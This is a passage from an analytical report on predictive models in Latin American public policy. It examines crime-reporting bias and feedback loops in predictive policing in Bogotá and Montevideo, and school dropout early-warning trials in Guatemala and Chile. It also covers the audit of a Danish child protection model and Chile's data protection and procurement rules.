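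The small simulated population probably exaggerates this problem, because chance would matter less with forty times as many crimes. On the other hand, the simulation uses the same reporting rate for every square in a district, and real districts are more varied. Usaquén is among Bogotá's wealthiest districts but also contains poor neighbourhoods such as El Codito. To correct the forecasts properly, the police would need a reporting rate for each square, which would take hundreds of surveys.

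Even the district rates are rough. If the survey divided its respondents evenly among districts, only about 68 people in Kennedy had been victims, and the margin of error on the 28 percent is about 11 points either way. The survey also recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes had happened, so a Kennedy resident robbed in Usaquén counts towards Kennedy's rate. This matters little for the simulation, which needed only plausible differences between districts, but it is a serious problem for a police force that wants to correct its maps.

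### Who loses, and what a live system might do

The errors in the simulation did not consistently harm poor districts. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a reporting rate of only 17 percent, but the rate in wealthy Usaquén was even lower. The researchers suspect that Usaquén's many burglaries and thefts seemed less worth reporting than violent crimes. The districts with too many hot spots included middle-class Antonio Nariño as well as Kennedy, which is working-class and poor. In Chile's child protection files, by contrast, the state consistently had more information about poorer families. An auditor who compared only rich and poor districts of Bogotá could miss the problem.

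The simulation is strong evidence that differences in reporting can distort such a model's predictions even under favourable conditions, but it doesn't include real patrols. Real patrols might deter crimes and change how many people report. If they halved the robberies in a square, its score would fall and the software might send the officers elsewhere. The simulation also can't show whether any police force in Bogotá made these errors, or how many crimes the errors caused or allowed.

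Other simulations make different assumptions about reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), on Baltimore, uses the same reporting probability for every neighbourhood, so the error found in the Bogotá study cannot arise in it, a limitation the Baltimore researchers acknowledge. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), on Bolivia, lets reporting rise with trust in the police and counts crimes and reports separately. So if a reform increases trust, police records can show more crime even when the number of victims has not risen. A hot spot model trained on those records would send more patrols to the places where trust had grown.

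Police records alone can point to possible gaps in crime reporting but cannot confirm them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method that compares areas with similar crime records and looks for places where reporting seems out of line. The paper stresses that such a divergence is not an estimate of the missing crimes.

### How a feedback loop develops

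The Bogotá simulation had no feedback loop, because its patrols created no new records. A loop can develop when they do:

1. Police records contain more crimes for one neighbourhood than for another, for whatever reason.
2. The software ranks the first neighbourhood higher, and the police send more patrols there.
3. The officers discover crimes that nobody would have reported, such as drug use. Similar crimes in the other neighbourhood go unrecorded because no officer is there.
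4. Analysts add the new records to the data, which raises the first neighbourhood's score.
5. The police send even more patrols there.

Ensign and colleagues studied this with a model of one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with a probability equal to that area's share of the crimes recorded so far. On each visit, the officer has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. B should therefore get 11 of every 21 visits, or about 52 percent.

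Suppose B already has 60 percent of the records. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is then

(0.6 × 0.11) ÷ (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.62

or slightly more than its current share. The same is true at any other starting share, so B's share keeps drifting upwards, and in the long run B gets all the visits. If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, the split settles at a random level that depends on the records at the start, and the system never learns that they are equal.

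Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people in A can call the police even when the officer is in B. The researchers derived a formula for the final split when both kinds of record count. Applied to the same two areas, it gives these results:

| Weight on crimes that patrols discover | B's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% | 52%, the correct share |

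The loop is therefore a serious danger for drug offences and a much smaller one for robberies, most of which the police learn about from victims. In the Oakland data, one area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, although daily drug use estimated from public health data was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents. When the model was run on these two areas using only incidents discovered by patrols, it ended up sending every patrol to the first area, although the correct share was 61 percent.

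They also found a way to correct the loop without changing the software. If the police visit one of two areas on 90 percent of days, analysts discard 90 percent of the crimes officers find there. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the correct rates. But the model assumes that residents' reports match real crime, which was not true in Bogotá, and the researchers warn that the correction might not work when that assumption is false.

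Police can also avoid most of the feedback loop by predicting different crimes. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, predicted only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because reports of these depend less on whether an officer is nearby. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the experiment involved 20,000 patrols and only four arrests, so arrests can hardly have distorted the data. Serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots. However, choosing these crimes does not correct the error from unreported crimes. American victims report only about a quarter of rapes and sexual assaults.

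### Montevideo's comparison of software and analysts

Uruguay's interior ministry bought a PredPol licence in late 2013 and classified the training data, according to Eticas Foundation. The main official account is *¿Cómo evitar el delito urbano?* (2018), a book the Inter-American Development Bank (BID in Spanish) published with the ministry. The police wanted above all to reduce *rapiñas*, robberies with violence or threats, which had risen by an average of 15 percent a year for three decades. Patrols had often gone wherever influential residents wanted them, and some officers had taken illegal payments to guard particular places.

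In 2015 the police in Montevideo tried two ways of choosing where to patrol. About half of the city's police stations used PredPol, which selected ten small squares in each station's area for every eight-hour shift. The other half used "critical areas" that police analysts drew from maps of past crimes, at first once a month. When officers were not answering emergencies, they had to spend at least 30 percent of their time in the chosen places, and the ministry checked this with the GPS in their radios.

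The comparison was unfair at first because the analysts' areas followed census boundaries and could be much larger than PredPol's squares, so patrols could meet their target more easily in the analysts' areas. The analysts then switched to squares of 100 by 100 metres, and later to individual stretches of street.

The ministry found no significant difference between PredPol's predictions and those of its analysts. CAF's *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia*, a set of slides from October 2015, calls this "predictive parity" and reports that robbery trends were similar under both methods. Officers struggled to spend enough time in the chosen places because emergency calls kept taking them away. Crime did not fall overall, but it fell significantly where patrols met their targets.

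The robbery figures are weak evidence that the two maps were equally good. If patrols rarely follow either map, robbery trends will be similar even if one map is much better. The fall in crime where patrols met their targets is also hard to interpret, since officers could meet those targets more easily when there were few emergencies. A later chapter of the book compares Montevideo with two nearby towns and links the combined police measures of 2013–2015 to a 1.2 to 3.2 percent drop in robberies. It does not separate PredPol's effect from that of new patrol units or extra officers.

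The comparison also could not test whether recorded crime was a good label for actual crime, because both methods used it. If victims in one neighbourhood rarely went to the police, the software and the analysts would both have overlooked that neighbourhood, and their agreement would have given the false reassurance that Jacobs and Wallach warn about. The ministry could have compared both maps with a survey asking people where they had been robbed.

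Eticas Foundation is also concerned that PredPol creates a feedback loop by sending police back to places with recorded petty crime. This could have happened in Montevideo, but the book gives no evidence that it did. If the data consisted mostly of robberies that victims had reported, any loop was probably weak.

### Why Montevideo preferred its analysts' maps

The ministry preferred its own maps for a practical reason. PredPol forecast ten squares for each of three daily shifts at 25 stations, or 273,750 forecasts a year. BID reports that the analysts' later method needed only one map a year, which suited patrol planning much better. Most of the city's robberies happened at about a hundred street corners, and if those corners stay much the same from month to month, a new forecast every eight hours adds little. It is unclear exactly when the ministry stopped using PredPol.

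The trial also showed that the way officers were deployed was a bigger obstacle than the choice of map. Officers who answered emergency calls could not also patrol hot spots, and too many of them worked the morning shift, when there was less crime. In April 2016 the police therefore started PADO, a programme whose officers did nothing but patrol hot spots, mostly on foot and between five in the afternoon and one in the morning. In Montevideo they covered 120 stretches of street, organized into 28 circuits.

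Robberies in the metropolitan area fell by 9 percent in PADO's first year, from 20,299 to 18,472. This comparison with the year before cannot show how much of the fall the patrols caused. The IDB's *Montevideo Hot Spots Policing Program*, an entry in the bank's evidence database, rates the approach as "promising".

PADO replaced the software but still used recorded robberies as its measure of crime. Police chose the stretches of street using robberies recorded in 2015 and local officers' knowledge, and at first considered only intersections with at least 15 recorded robberies. An intersection with 40 robberies would have been excluded if only a third of the victims had gone to the police.

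### Argentina's security AI unit

Argentina's security ministry gave a new unit a far broader task. Resolution 710/2024, which the official gazette published on 29 July 2024, created the Artificial Intelligence Unit Applied to Security (UIAAS) within the ministry's cybercrime directorate. Its stated mission is to use artificial intelligence for "the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crime and its connections", and its mandate includes predicting crimes. World Law Group's *Argentina creates the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security* (2024) lists the unit's first function as patrolling open social networks, websites and the dark web to investigate crimes and detect serious security risks.

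Santiago González Bellengeri, the official in charge, described a more modest aim in La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024), saying the unit would use the tool to improve existing procedures. This could mean little more than searching public posts faster, which requires no forecasting.

The resolution met opposition at once. On 21 August, seven organizations, including Amnesty International's Argentine branch and the human rights group CELS, sent the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, a freedom of information request about the unit (CELS, *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, 2024). Five members of the Chamber of Deputies introduced a bill to annul the resolution (Biasi, Schlotthauer and colleagues, 2024). A separate proposal in the chamber was a request for the government to describe the unit's objectives, functions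 and scope (Cámara de Diputados, 2024). It is unclear whether anyone challenged the resolution in court, or what the unit had done by 2026.

The unit's mission also gives outsiders very little to check. Montevideo's police could compare two methods because both predicted crime at particular places. "Crime and its connections" could cover a robbery on a street corner, a fraud or a threat on social media, and each would need its own label and response. Reporting bias would also differ. Police learn about most robberies from victims, but officers who patrol social media find the posts themselves, so the records would depend on where they search. If the ministry trained a model on those records, it would risk the same feedback loop as with drug arrests.

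## School dropout alerts: a target that could be checked

A forecast that a pupil will leave school is much easier to check than a forecast of crime. If a ministry predicts that a girl will stop after sixth grade, the next year's enrolment records show whether she did. These records don't depend on anyone reporting to the police, and they cover both the pupils the model flagged and those it didn't, so officials can count false alarms and missed cases. The label is also close to the construct, because a ministry that wants children to stay in school cares directly about whether they enrol.

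The most detailed evidence on a dropout alert comes from Guatemala, where schooling is compulsory through ninth grade but nearly 40 percent of sixth graders leave before then. In 2018 the education ministry tested a programme called ENTRE in a randomized trial of 4,000 state primary schools. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, a World Bank paper by Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), reports the results. The bank helped design the programme, so it has a stake in the findings.

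### How Guatemala flagged pupils

Guatemala's school database gives each pupil an identification number and has recorded grades, age, sex and enrolment since 2011. *Predicting School Dropout with Administrative Data*, by Adelman, Haimovich and colleagues, reports that fairly simple regression models fitted to these records correctly identify about 80 percent of the sixth graders who will leave before seventh grade. The paper also presents similar models for Honduras.

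Heads and teachers already had to flag pupils at risk, but their flags covered fewer than 5 percent of those who later dropped out. Each flag created extra paperwork for teachers, so they may have recognized more at-risk pupils than they reported.

The 80 percent is a true positive rate. Haimovich and colleagues give no false positive rate, but suppose it was 20 percent. In the schools that received the programme, about 36 of every 100 sixth graders had been dropping out. The model would flag 29 of those 36 and 13 of the 64 who stayed, so 69 percent of the students it flagged would be dropouts. Dropout in Guatemala was common enough for a simple model to produce a useful list.

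The World Bank's *Who will drop out of school?* uses a simulation to compare this list with the usual method of directing help to poor municipalities or to schools with high dropout. It estimates that choosing individual pupils could cut the share of misdirected resources by 30 to 80 percent, but warns that accurate prediction is only a first step. Somebody still has to decide who receives the names and what those recipients should do.

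### What the schools received

Before it sent out any names, the ministry limited the trial to areas with relatively many secondary schools, since advice cannot keep pupils in school where there is no school for them to attend. Guatemala's poorest departments have only one secondary school for every 400 to 500 young people of secondary school age. The ministry also left out very small schools and those where the model found nobody at risk. It then drew 4,000 of the remaining 6,037 schools and assigned them at random to four groups of 1,000.

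Three of the groups received a half-day of training for the head and the sixth-grade teachers, a 13-page guide and a letter from the minister. Participants practised explaining to pupils how much more people earn with extra schooling. They learned which scholarships existed and why they should help poor families fill in the forms. The trainers also told them to use their own judgement to focus on pupils at risk.

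In two of these groups, the head also got a list naming the school's high-risk sixth graders. The letter and the training warned against stigmatizing them. One of the two groups then received five monthly reminders on the website that heads use for administration. The first reminder offered certificates and a mention in a national newspaper to the schools that reduced dropout most, and the last warned heads that they could miss this chance. The fourth group received nothing and served as the control.

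### The effect on dropout

Assignment to the programme reduced dropout by 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.1 points. About 35 in every 100 pupils still left, compared with the 36 who would have left otherwise, a relative reduction of roughly 4 percent.

By chance, the schools assigned to the programme started with slightly higher dropout than the control schools (36 percent against 34). The researchers therefore compared the year-to-year change in each school's dropout rate and adjusted for pupils' age, sex and predicted risk. Without these adjustments, the estimate is 1.0 points with a standard error of 1.8, too imprecise to show whether the programme had an effect. The main result depends on the assumption that dropout would have changed by the same amount in both sets of schools without the programme.

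To test this assumption, they repeated the analysis for the previous year, when the programme did not exist, and found no effect. The published standard error for this check rounds to zero, which is implausible for a sample of about the same size and may be a mistake in the table. The separate results for boys and girls are more believable, with differences of 0.2 points and standard errors of 0.6.

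The interval of 0.5 to 2.1 points may also be too narrow. The tables treat a school's results in two successive years as independent, although the ministry assigned whole schools. Treating both years as one unit would probably widen the interval to about 0.2 to 2.4 points. The trial's public registration, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez 2019), is dated ten months after the training, so it could not commit the researchers to a method before the programme began. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

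About 81 percent of the schools in the programme said they had received the guide, but so did 32 percent of the control schools. If the programme worked only through the guide, its effect on schools that received the guide because of their assignment was about 1.3 ÷ (0.81 − 0.32), or 2.7 points. The researchers' estimate, from schools that answered a later survey, is 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.3, which gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.6 points.

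A minister considering a national programme could expect dropout to fall by about 2.2 to 2.5 points compared with having no programme, if the effect were the same everywhere and 81 percent of schools took part. The 1.3 figure is too low for this decision because a third of the control schools had the guide, and the 3.1 figure is too high because some schools will always miss the training.

### Whether the list helped

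Because the ministry added one component at a time, the groups can be compared with each other:

| Group | Said they received the guide | Said they received a list | Fall in dropout, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and guide | 81% | 25% | 1.5 (0.5) |
| Training, guide and list | 80% | 62% | 1.1 (0.5) |
| Training, guide, list and reminders | 81% | 65% | 1.3 (0.5) |
| Control | 32% | 11% | – |

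The training and guide account for most of the effect, and there is no sign that the list or the reminders added to it. Some school heads told interviewers that the reminders were too frequent and confusing.

However, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the list. Dropout was 0.4 points higher in schools with the list than in schools with the training alone, and since the groups are the same size, that difference should have a standard error of about 0.5. The list could therefore have reduced dropout by up to a further 0.6 points or increased it by up to 1.4. More than a third of the schools that should have received a list did not report getting one. But a quarter of the training-only schools reported getting a list the ministry had never made, so these answers are not very reliable. No group received the list without the training, so the trial did not measure the effect of a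 list on its own, which is how some governments use one.

The programme mainly helped the pupils whom the model rated most likely to leave. Their dropout rate fell by 2.9 points (standard error 1.2), while pupils with the lowest predicted risk saw no change. Ranking by risk can conflict with ranking by benefit, but here both picked out much the same pupils. However, the effect on high-risk pupils was about as large (3.2 points) in schools that had the training but not the list. Teachers who had been told why dropout mattered and what to do about it seem to have reached many of these pupils without the model.

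The list may have changed which pupils teachers helped. Before the programme, heads and teachers marked boys as at risk 50 percent more often than girls, although boys were 13 percent less likely to leave. In schools with only the training, dropout fell by 3.2 percentage points among boys and not at all among girls. In schools that also had the list, it fell by 1.1 points among both boys and girls. Haimovich and colleagues suggest that the list corrected a biased view of who was at risk. That is plausible, but the decrease in the effect on boys is statistically clearer than the increase in the effect on girls. The list may have spread a fixed amount of teachers' attention more evenly without preventing more dropout overall.

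### What it cost

The programme cost $2.91 per pupil, including its design and the value of teachers' and heads' time, or $1.85 without the design. With a 1.3-point effect, that is about $224 or $142 for each additional pupil who stayed. Guatemala spends more than $530 a year on each primary pupil, so the programme looks cheap even if the true effect is half as large.

Haimovich and colleagues also calculate benefits of almost $19 for every dollar spent. This figure is much less certain because it adds up 40 years of estimated extra earnings for pupils the researchers had followed for one year.

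The training and guide made up about 92 percent of the cost, so a ministry that already has the database can add a list for very little, and even a small benefit would justify the expense. But the evidence is for the training and guide, which a ministry would be dropping if it sent only the list to save money.

### Salta's 397 names

Salta's platform also had a dropout model. Governor Urtubey's claim that 397 children out of 3,000 would "inexorably" leave school was much easier to test than his claim about future pregnancies. According to LIAA's transcript, the province had identified the children "with name and surname", so officials could have looked them up in later enrolment records and published how many had left. WIRED reported that the province had released no such figures by 2022.

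Eticas Foundation gives the dropout model a false positive rate of 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the governor's list. If the model wrongly flagged a fifth of the children who would stay, and flagged only 397 in total, then at most 1,985 of the 3,000 would stay. More than a thousand would leave, and the model would miss at least that many. The rate and the list probably came from different thresholds or different groups of children. The 20 percent may instead be the share of flagged children who stayed, but then about 79 of the 397 did not leave, so leaving was not inevitable for the children on the list.

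It is also unclear what label the dropout model used, because the published code and LIAA's criticism concern only the pregnancy model. If the label came from the same household survey, it described children who had already left school, and the model had the same timing error as the pregnancy model. If it came from later enrolment records, the forecast could have been reasonable.

Even a good forecast would not have justified the word "inexorably". A government identifies children at risk so that it can help them stay, and if the help works, the prediction turns out to be wrong. Suppose Salta had helped all 397 children and 300 of them had left anyway. The other 97 might have stayed because of the help, or they might have stayed without it. Enrolment records are not enough to tell which explanation is right without a comparison group. Guatemala had one, but no public document shows that Salta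 did, or what its staff did for the children on the list.

According to Todo Jujuy, an Argentine news site, Salta has since introduced a digital system that lets schools follow pupils' progress and warn those at risk. Nothing in the report links the system to the earlier model.

### Chile replaced its model with simpler alerts

Chile began its own early warning system in 2019, built jointly by the education and social development ministries. *Camino hacia la inclusión educativa* (Almeyda, Amenábar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how the system used machine learning to rank pupils from seventh grade to the end of secondary school by their risk of dropping out. It used school records and several of the data sources behind the Child Alert System. School heads who chose to log in saw the 10 percent of pupils at highest risk.

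Between May and December 2021, only 7.9 percent of schools used the alert system. The pandemic is partly to blame, since the system launched nationally in 2020 and there are no attendance records for 2020 or 2021. But users also did not fully understand the alerts. An official told Almeyda and colleagues that it was not obvious what it meant for a pupil to be marked as at risk.

The ministry has replaced the score with alerts that any teacher can explain. One alert shows that a pupil is no longer enrolled anywhere, and another shows that attendance has fallen below 85 percent, the legal minimum for moving up a year. Staff can also enter an alert if they are worried about a pupil. The new system covers all pupils from nursery to the end of secondary school.

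These alerts are easier to act on, but they are not necessarily better forecasts. An alert that a pupil is no longer enrolled comes after she has left. The attendance alert comes earlier but flags far more pupils than will drop out. The ministry expected about a third of all pupils to miss more than 15 percent of classes in 2022, according to SUMMA's *Ficha técnica de la intervención* (2023), a project plan from an education research organization. Only about 1.6 percent of pupils leave in a year, so at most one in twenty of those flagged would be a future dropout. The alert makes more sense if the ministry treats poor attendance as a problem in itself, because a pupil who misses a day every week needs help whether or not she is going to leave.

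Staff at 10,444 schools can now log in to the system, renamed Chile Presente, according to *Chile Presente*, a set of slides by Bustos, the ministry's national coordinator. The pilot, which started in 2024, covered 97 schools in four areas, far fewer than the 1,732 in the 2023 plan. The national dropout rate fell from 1.66 percent in 2023 to 1.57 percent in 2024, but most of the country did not have the system until 2025, so it can have contributed little to that fall.

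The 2023 plan called for an evaluation of the system's effects that would compare schools without random assignment. The evaluation was under way in October 2024, when Godoy (2024) interviewed María José Sepúlveda, SUMMA's director of evaluation, for *The importance of data in the protection of our student's educational trajectories*. She said the system had reached the pilot schools near the end of the school year, when staff were already overloaded. It is unclear what the evaluation has found. Comparing the 97 schools with others would need care, because the ministry chose areas with high dropout, where rates might have fallen even without the system.

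Peru's education ministry has a similar tool, Alerta Escuela, which uses national enrolment records to show head teachers the pupils at risk of interrupting their studies. Those records would let Peru count the tool's errors, as Guatemala can. To find out whether the alerts help, Peru would also need to compare schools that received them with schools that did not, or that received them later.

### What enrolment records miss

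Chile employs staff to find children who have dropped out and bring them back to school. Godoy reports that before the new platform, these staff sometimes went looking for children who had only moved to another school or city, because officials updated their lists once or twice a semester and did not combine all the available records. The platform now updates the list every two weeks.

In Guatemala, a pupil missing from the next year's database counted as a dropout, even if she was missing only because someone had mistyped her identification number. Errors like this should have little effect on the trial. If, in every group of schools, the ministry loses track of 5 percent of the pupils who stay, a true reduction of 1.37 points appears as 1.30. Such errors matter more for the list of names, because if a ministry often loses track of children who migrate, a model trained on its records will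 learn to predict migration as well as dropout. Officials in Chile found that foreign pupils were hard to identify in their records.

Schools in Chile also have an incentive to record absent pupils as present, because they report attendance to the ministry through the system that determines their subsidies. Guatemala's primary schools had less opportunity to inflate their own results, because the outcome depended on whether the pupil enrolled in seventh grade, usually at another school.

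The Guatemalan trial measured whether pupils were enrolled in April 2019, but not whether they attended regularly, understood their lessons or finished ninth grade, so a pupil who enrolled because of the programme and left in June still counts as a success.

An alert also doesn't show what a pupil needs. Almeyda and colleagues point out that poor attendance or low grades are often symptoms of a problem rather than its cause, so schools have to find out what is wrong before they can help. A pupil who misses school because he works may need a grant, and one who cannot follow the maths may need a tutor. SUMMA's *Revisión de estrategias para la permanencia escolar y revinculación educativa* (2025) lists early warning systems as one of seven kinds of measure against dropout, along with cash transfers, tutoring and work with families. A school that has these other measures available can use alerts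 to decide which pupils to offer them to first.

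## What audits and disclosure rules can catch

A ministry can check a dropout forecast against its own enrolment records. Outsiders examined most of the other systems, and what they could find depended on the access officials gave them. In Aránguiz Villagrán's guide, an algorithmic audit covers a system's design, data, development and effects, but auditors rarely get access to all of these.

### Public descriptions and released documents

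A public description usually gives an aim, a list of data sources and some claims by officials. That can be enough to show that part of the specification is missing. Salta's officials never said what would happen to a flagged girl, and Argentina's security ministry named no particular crime for its AI unit to predict. Montevideo's published account of its trial showed that the software and the analysts used the same police records.

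A description of a prediction system is a poor basis for diagnosing faults in its data. Macías (2025), writing for the Mexican digital rights group R3D, reports that the data behind Chile's Child Alert System excluded children from high-income families. The builders' report shows that these children were in the data, but with less information about them. A ministry can fix an exclusion by adding the missing children, but to fill in incomplete records it needs a new source of information about children it already lists.

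Documents can also show which label was used, which children were left out of the training data and how the system performed in tests. Chile's documents showed that the builders had tried five labels and that the scores identified few of the children who died. However, officials choose what to release, as with Chile's pilot results and Colombia's Sisbén formula. According to Macías, the results of outside evaluations of Chile's programme are still not public. A document may also describe a system that has since changed.

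### The Danish audit: a model without its data

*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) shows what an auditor can learn from a model's weights. It examines Decision Support, which scored Danish children reported to child protection services. Researchers inspired by Allegheny County's tool built it to help social workers assess each report within the required 24 hours. Two municipalities tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. The auditors used a freedom of information request to get the model's nine inputs and their weights, but did not get the data. The developers declined to share their code or evaluation.

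The label counted a child as maltreated if any of these things happened within six months of a report:

- the child went into foster care or a similar placement;
- the authorities received a severe report, meaning abuse of the child, a crime by the child or substance abuse by a parent;
- a preventive measure began.

In Danish law, preventive measures range from foster care to a place in a youth club, and the documents did not specify which ones counted. An auditor could find that fault without the weights. Having the weights also let Hansen and colleagues calculate scores for invented children, changing one fact at a time.

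For a child with no recorded history, the published weights reduce to

score = −0.035 + 0.0112 × age in years

A report of physical or sexual abuse adds 0.148 more to the score than a less serious report, but 14 extra years of age add 0.157. A 15-year-old reported for skipping school therefore scores higher than a one-year-old reported as a victim of abuse, if their records are otherwise the same.

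The developers converted these scores to a scale from 1 to 10, with a tenth of their predictions in each band. In the pilot, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect got a 1. The social worker had rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating. Under the published weights, a two-year-old can get a 1 only if the model leaves the current report out of its count of the child's recent reports. The auditors' examples assume that the model includes it. In those examples, a newborn whose parents have substance abuse problems gets a 6, and a 12-year-old reported for something like truancy gets a 7. If the model left the current report out of that count, those scores would be 4 and 5.

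The auditors could not tell from the weights why age matters so much. Hansen and colleagues point out that Danish authorities receive more reports about older children, and that young children may be unable to describe abuse. The label may also contribute, because it counts crimes by the child, which toddlers do not commit. If the auditors had had the data, they could have trained a separate model on each part of the label to see where the age effect came from.

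The weights do help answer another question the auditors left open, which is how common the label was. The developers rescaled every input to average zero, so the constant in this kind of linear regression equals the average of the label. The constant is 0.1175, so about 12 percent of the reports were probably followed by one of the listed outcomes. The auditors had estimated about 70 percent from national statistics that included every preventive measure. The gap suggests that the developers counted only some of the measures. The top band began at a predicted value of 0.237, so a child who only just got a 10 had an estimated chance of the outcome of roughly one in four. A social worker who saw a red 10 could easily have assumed a much higher risk.

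Some of the faults the audit found were probably less serious than they sound. The developers rescaled the inputs before splitting the data, which let information from the test records leak into training. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which comparable errors changed the AUC by up to 0.35. Here the leaked information consisted of averages, which hardly differ between the full set of about 120,000 reports and 70 percent of them. Salta's near-copies were a far worse problem. The auditors also object that severe reports appear in both the inputs and the label. Using past events to forecast later ones is reasonable, but it favours children whom officials already consider serious cases, as SENAME's records did in Chile.

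A researcher watched social workers use the scores and interviewed them. The social workers changed their own rating in 21 percent of cases after seeing the model's. One raised a 16-year-old's rating from 4 to 8 because the model gave a 10. If a high score leads a social worker to place a child in care, the prediction then counts as correct. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation, and nobody could measure it from the model's weights.

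### Data, and what happened to the people scored

Auditors with the full data can recalculate the base rate, the precision and the errors for each group, and can check when officials entered each fact. Camacho and Conover found altered Sisbén scores because they had every answer and the scoring formula. But even complete files contain only what somebody recorded, so the Bogotá researchers needed a survey of victims.

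The outcomes of flagged people are the hardest information to get, and auditors cannot interpret them without a comparison group like the one in Guatemala's trial. Complaints catch some errors but are a poor substitute. Macías describes a disabled former sugarcane worker in Brazil whose pension claim was refused because a government app had mistaken her for a man. She knew about the refusal and could object to it, but a child whom a risk model overlooks receives no refusal to contest.

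### Six tests to run before anyone uses a score

Aránguiz Villagrán places the audit after a system has begun operating, ideally at the end of a pilot. Hansen and colleagues want audits during development, before a fault has harmed anyone. The earlier date is better for finding a badly chosen target, because a ministry can still change it cheaply. A ministry could run the first five of these tests without contacting a single family:

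1. Write down the decision that the score will change, who will make it and what will happen to a flagged person. If staff would act the same way whatever the score, they do not need it.
2. Compare the scores with a second outcome from a different source, such as hospital injuries for a child protection model or a victim survey for a crime model. Then check whether people with the same score do equally badly in each group.
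3. Train the model on earlier years and test it on a later one, using only what the files contained at the time of each prediction. A random split, which Chile and Denmark both used, cannot show whether a model survives a change in the law or in how officials keep records.
4. Compare the model with a simple rule that staff could apply by hand.
5. Measure precision for the number of cases that staff can handle.
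6. Test the intervention, preferably by assigning it at random.

The fourth test matters because a complex model may predict only slightly better than a simple one. Hansen and colleagues cite a study in which 160 teams used detailed data on thousands of families to predict how children's lives would turn out. None predicted accurately, and the best did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The Danish developers compared their regression with a decision tree and a random forest, but the audit mentions no comparison with a plain count of recent reports.

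An invented town shows how the fourth and fifth tests work together. It has 20,000 children, of whom courts will separate 100 from their families within two years, and its local office has enough staff to contact 240 families:

| Children the office contacts | Number | Later separated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent of scores | 1,000 | 74 | 7% |
| Highest scores, up to the limit of staff | 240 | 34 | 14% |
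| Most closed cases in the family | 240 | 26 | 11% |
| Drawn at random | 240 | about 1 | 0.5% |

The model would give the town eight more correct contacts than counting closed cases would. A report on the model might highlight that its top 5 percent includes 74 percent of the separations, but the office will never reach most of those children. The eight extra contacts may be worth having, but officials should weigh them against the cost of the software and the difficulty of explaining a score to a parent.

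The sixth test has to cover the score as well as the service. A trial that only offers places at random among families who qualify can make a useless score look good, because a helpful service will help many of the families it reaches, however the office found them. To test the score, a ministry also has to compare offices that use the ranking with offices that rely on referrals.

### What the rules required in late 2026

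The main rules and proposals in Chile, Colombia and Brazil mostly concern whether people can learn about a system, obtain an explanation or ask a human to review a decision. None of them clearly requires a ministry to justify its choice of target.

Chile's data protection law, Law 21.719, appeared in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2024), and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In November, Congress approved a delay until 15 October 2027, partly because the agency that will enforce the law did not yet exist (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The agency should have been operating by 1 June (Marusic, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, 2026). According to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), the delay bill was ready to become law after the lower house's vote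 and provides for early appointment of the agency's council. It is unclear whether the government published the delay before 1 December. An earlier version of the bill left the law's substantive duties unchanged (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026).

The law's Article 8 bis restricts decisions based only on automated processing. Devoto (2026) describes rights to an explanation and to human review among Chile's new safeguards. These could help someone denied a benefit by software, but they fit the Child Alert System badly. A coordinator and a case manager stand between the score and the family, so the ministry could argue that no automated decision takes place. A mother might also learn from an explanation that an old court file raised her son's score, but not why the model predicts separation in the first place.

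The law's duty to assess the impact of risky data processing is more promising, because it could make officials explain what a system is for before they build it. El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), an opinion column, argues that this work should not wait for the agency. But the agency still has to publish its guidance, which could ask officials to justify the target or only to describe the data and its security. Chile's Consejo para la Transparencia has also recommended that public bodies publish information about their automated systems. Its recommendations are not binding, and a ministry could follow them by accurately describing a badly chosen target.

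Chile has come closest to checking models through its purchasing rules. In December 2022 ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, issued standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects. The terms required suppliers to analyse bias and risk and document the results. Kaye reports in *When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* that public bodies had to use the terms for about a year. ChileCompra withdrew them in December 2023 because of a new procurement law.

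Kaye interviewed Rodrigo Moya, who managed two projects under these terms at SUSESO, an agency that hears appeals over medical leave. Moya said the terms had pushed the agency to spend time on ethical questions despite pressure from deadlines and budgets. But he thought they gave too much weight to price and offered no guidance on how staff should combine a model's output with their own judgement.

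Assessments of the agency's two models used measures such as the statistical parity difference, which subtracts one group's rate of favourable decisions from another's. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of women's claims and 60 percent of men's. The difference is zero, but if women's claims are valid more often, the model may still be wrongly refusing more of them. Because the measure uses only the model's decisions, it can give auditors a reason to check the label but cannot show whether the label is right.

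GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, supplied the assessment tools and helped SUSESO apply them. The university also helped build the Child Alert System, so it knows these problems well, but a ministry that hired it to build a model would need a different auditor.

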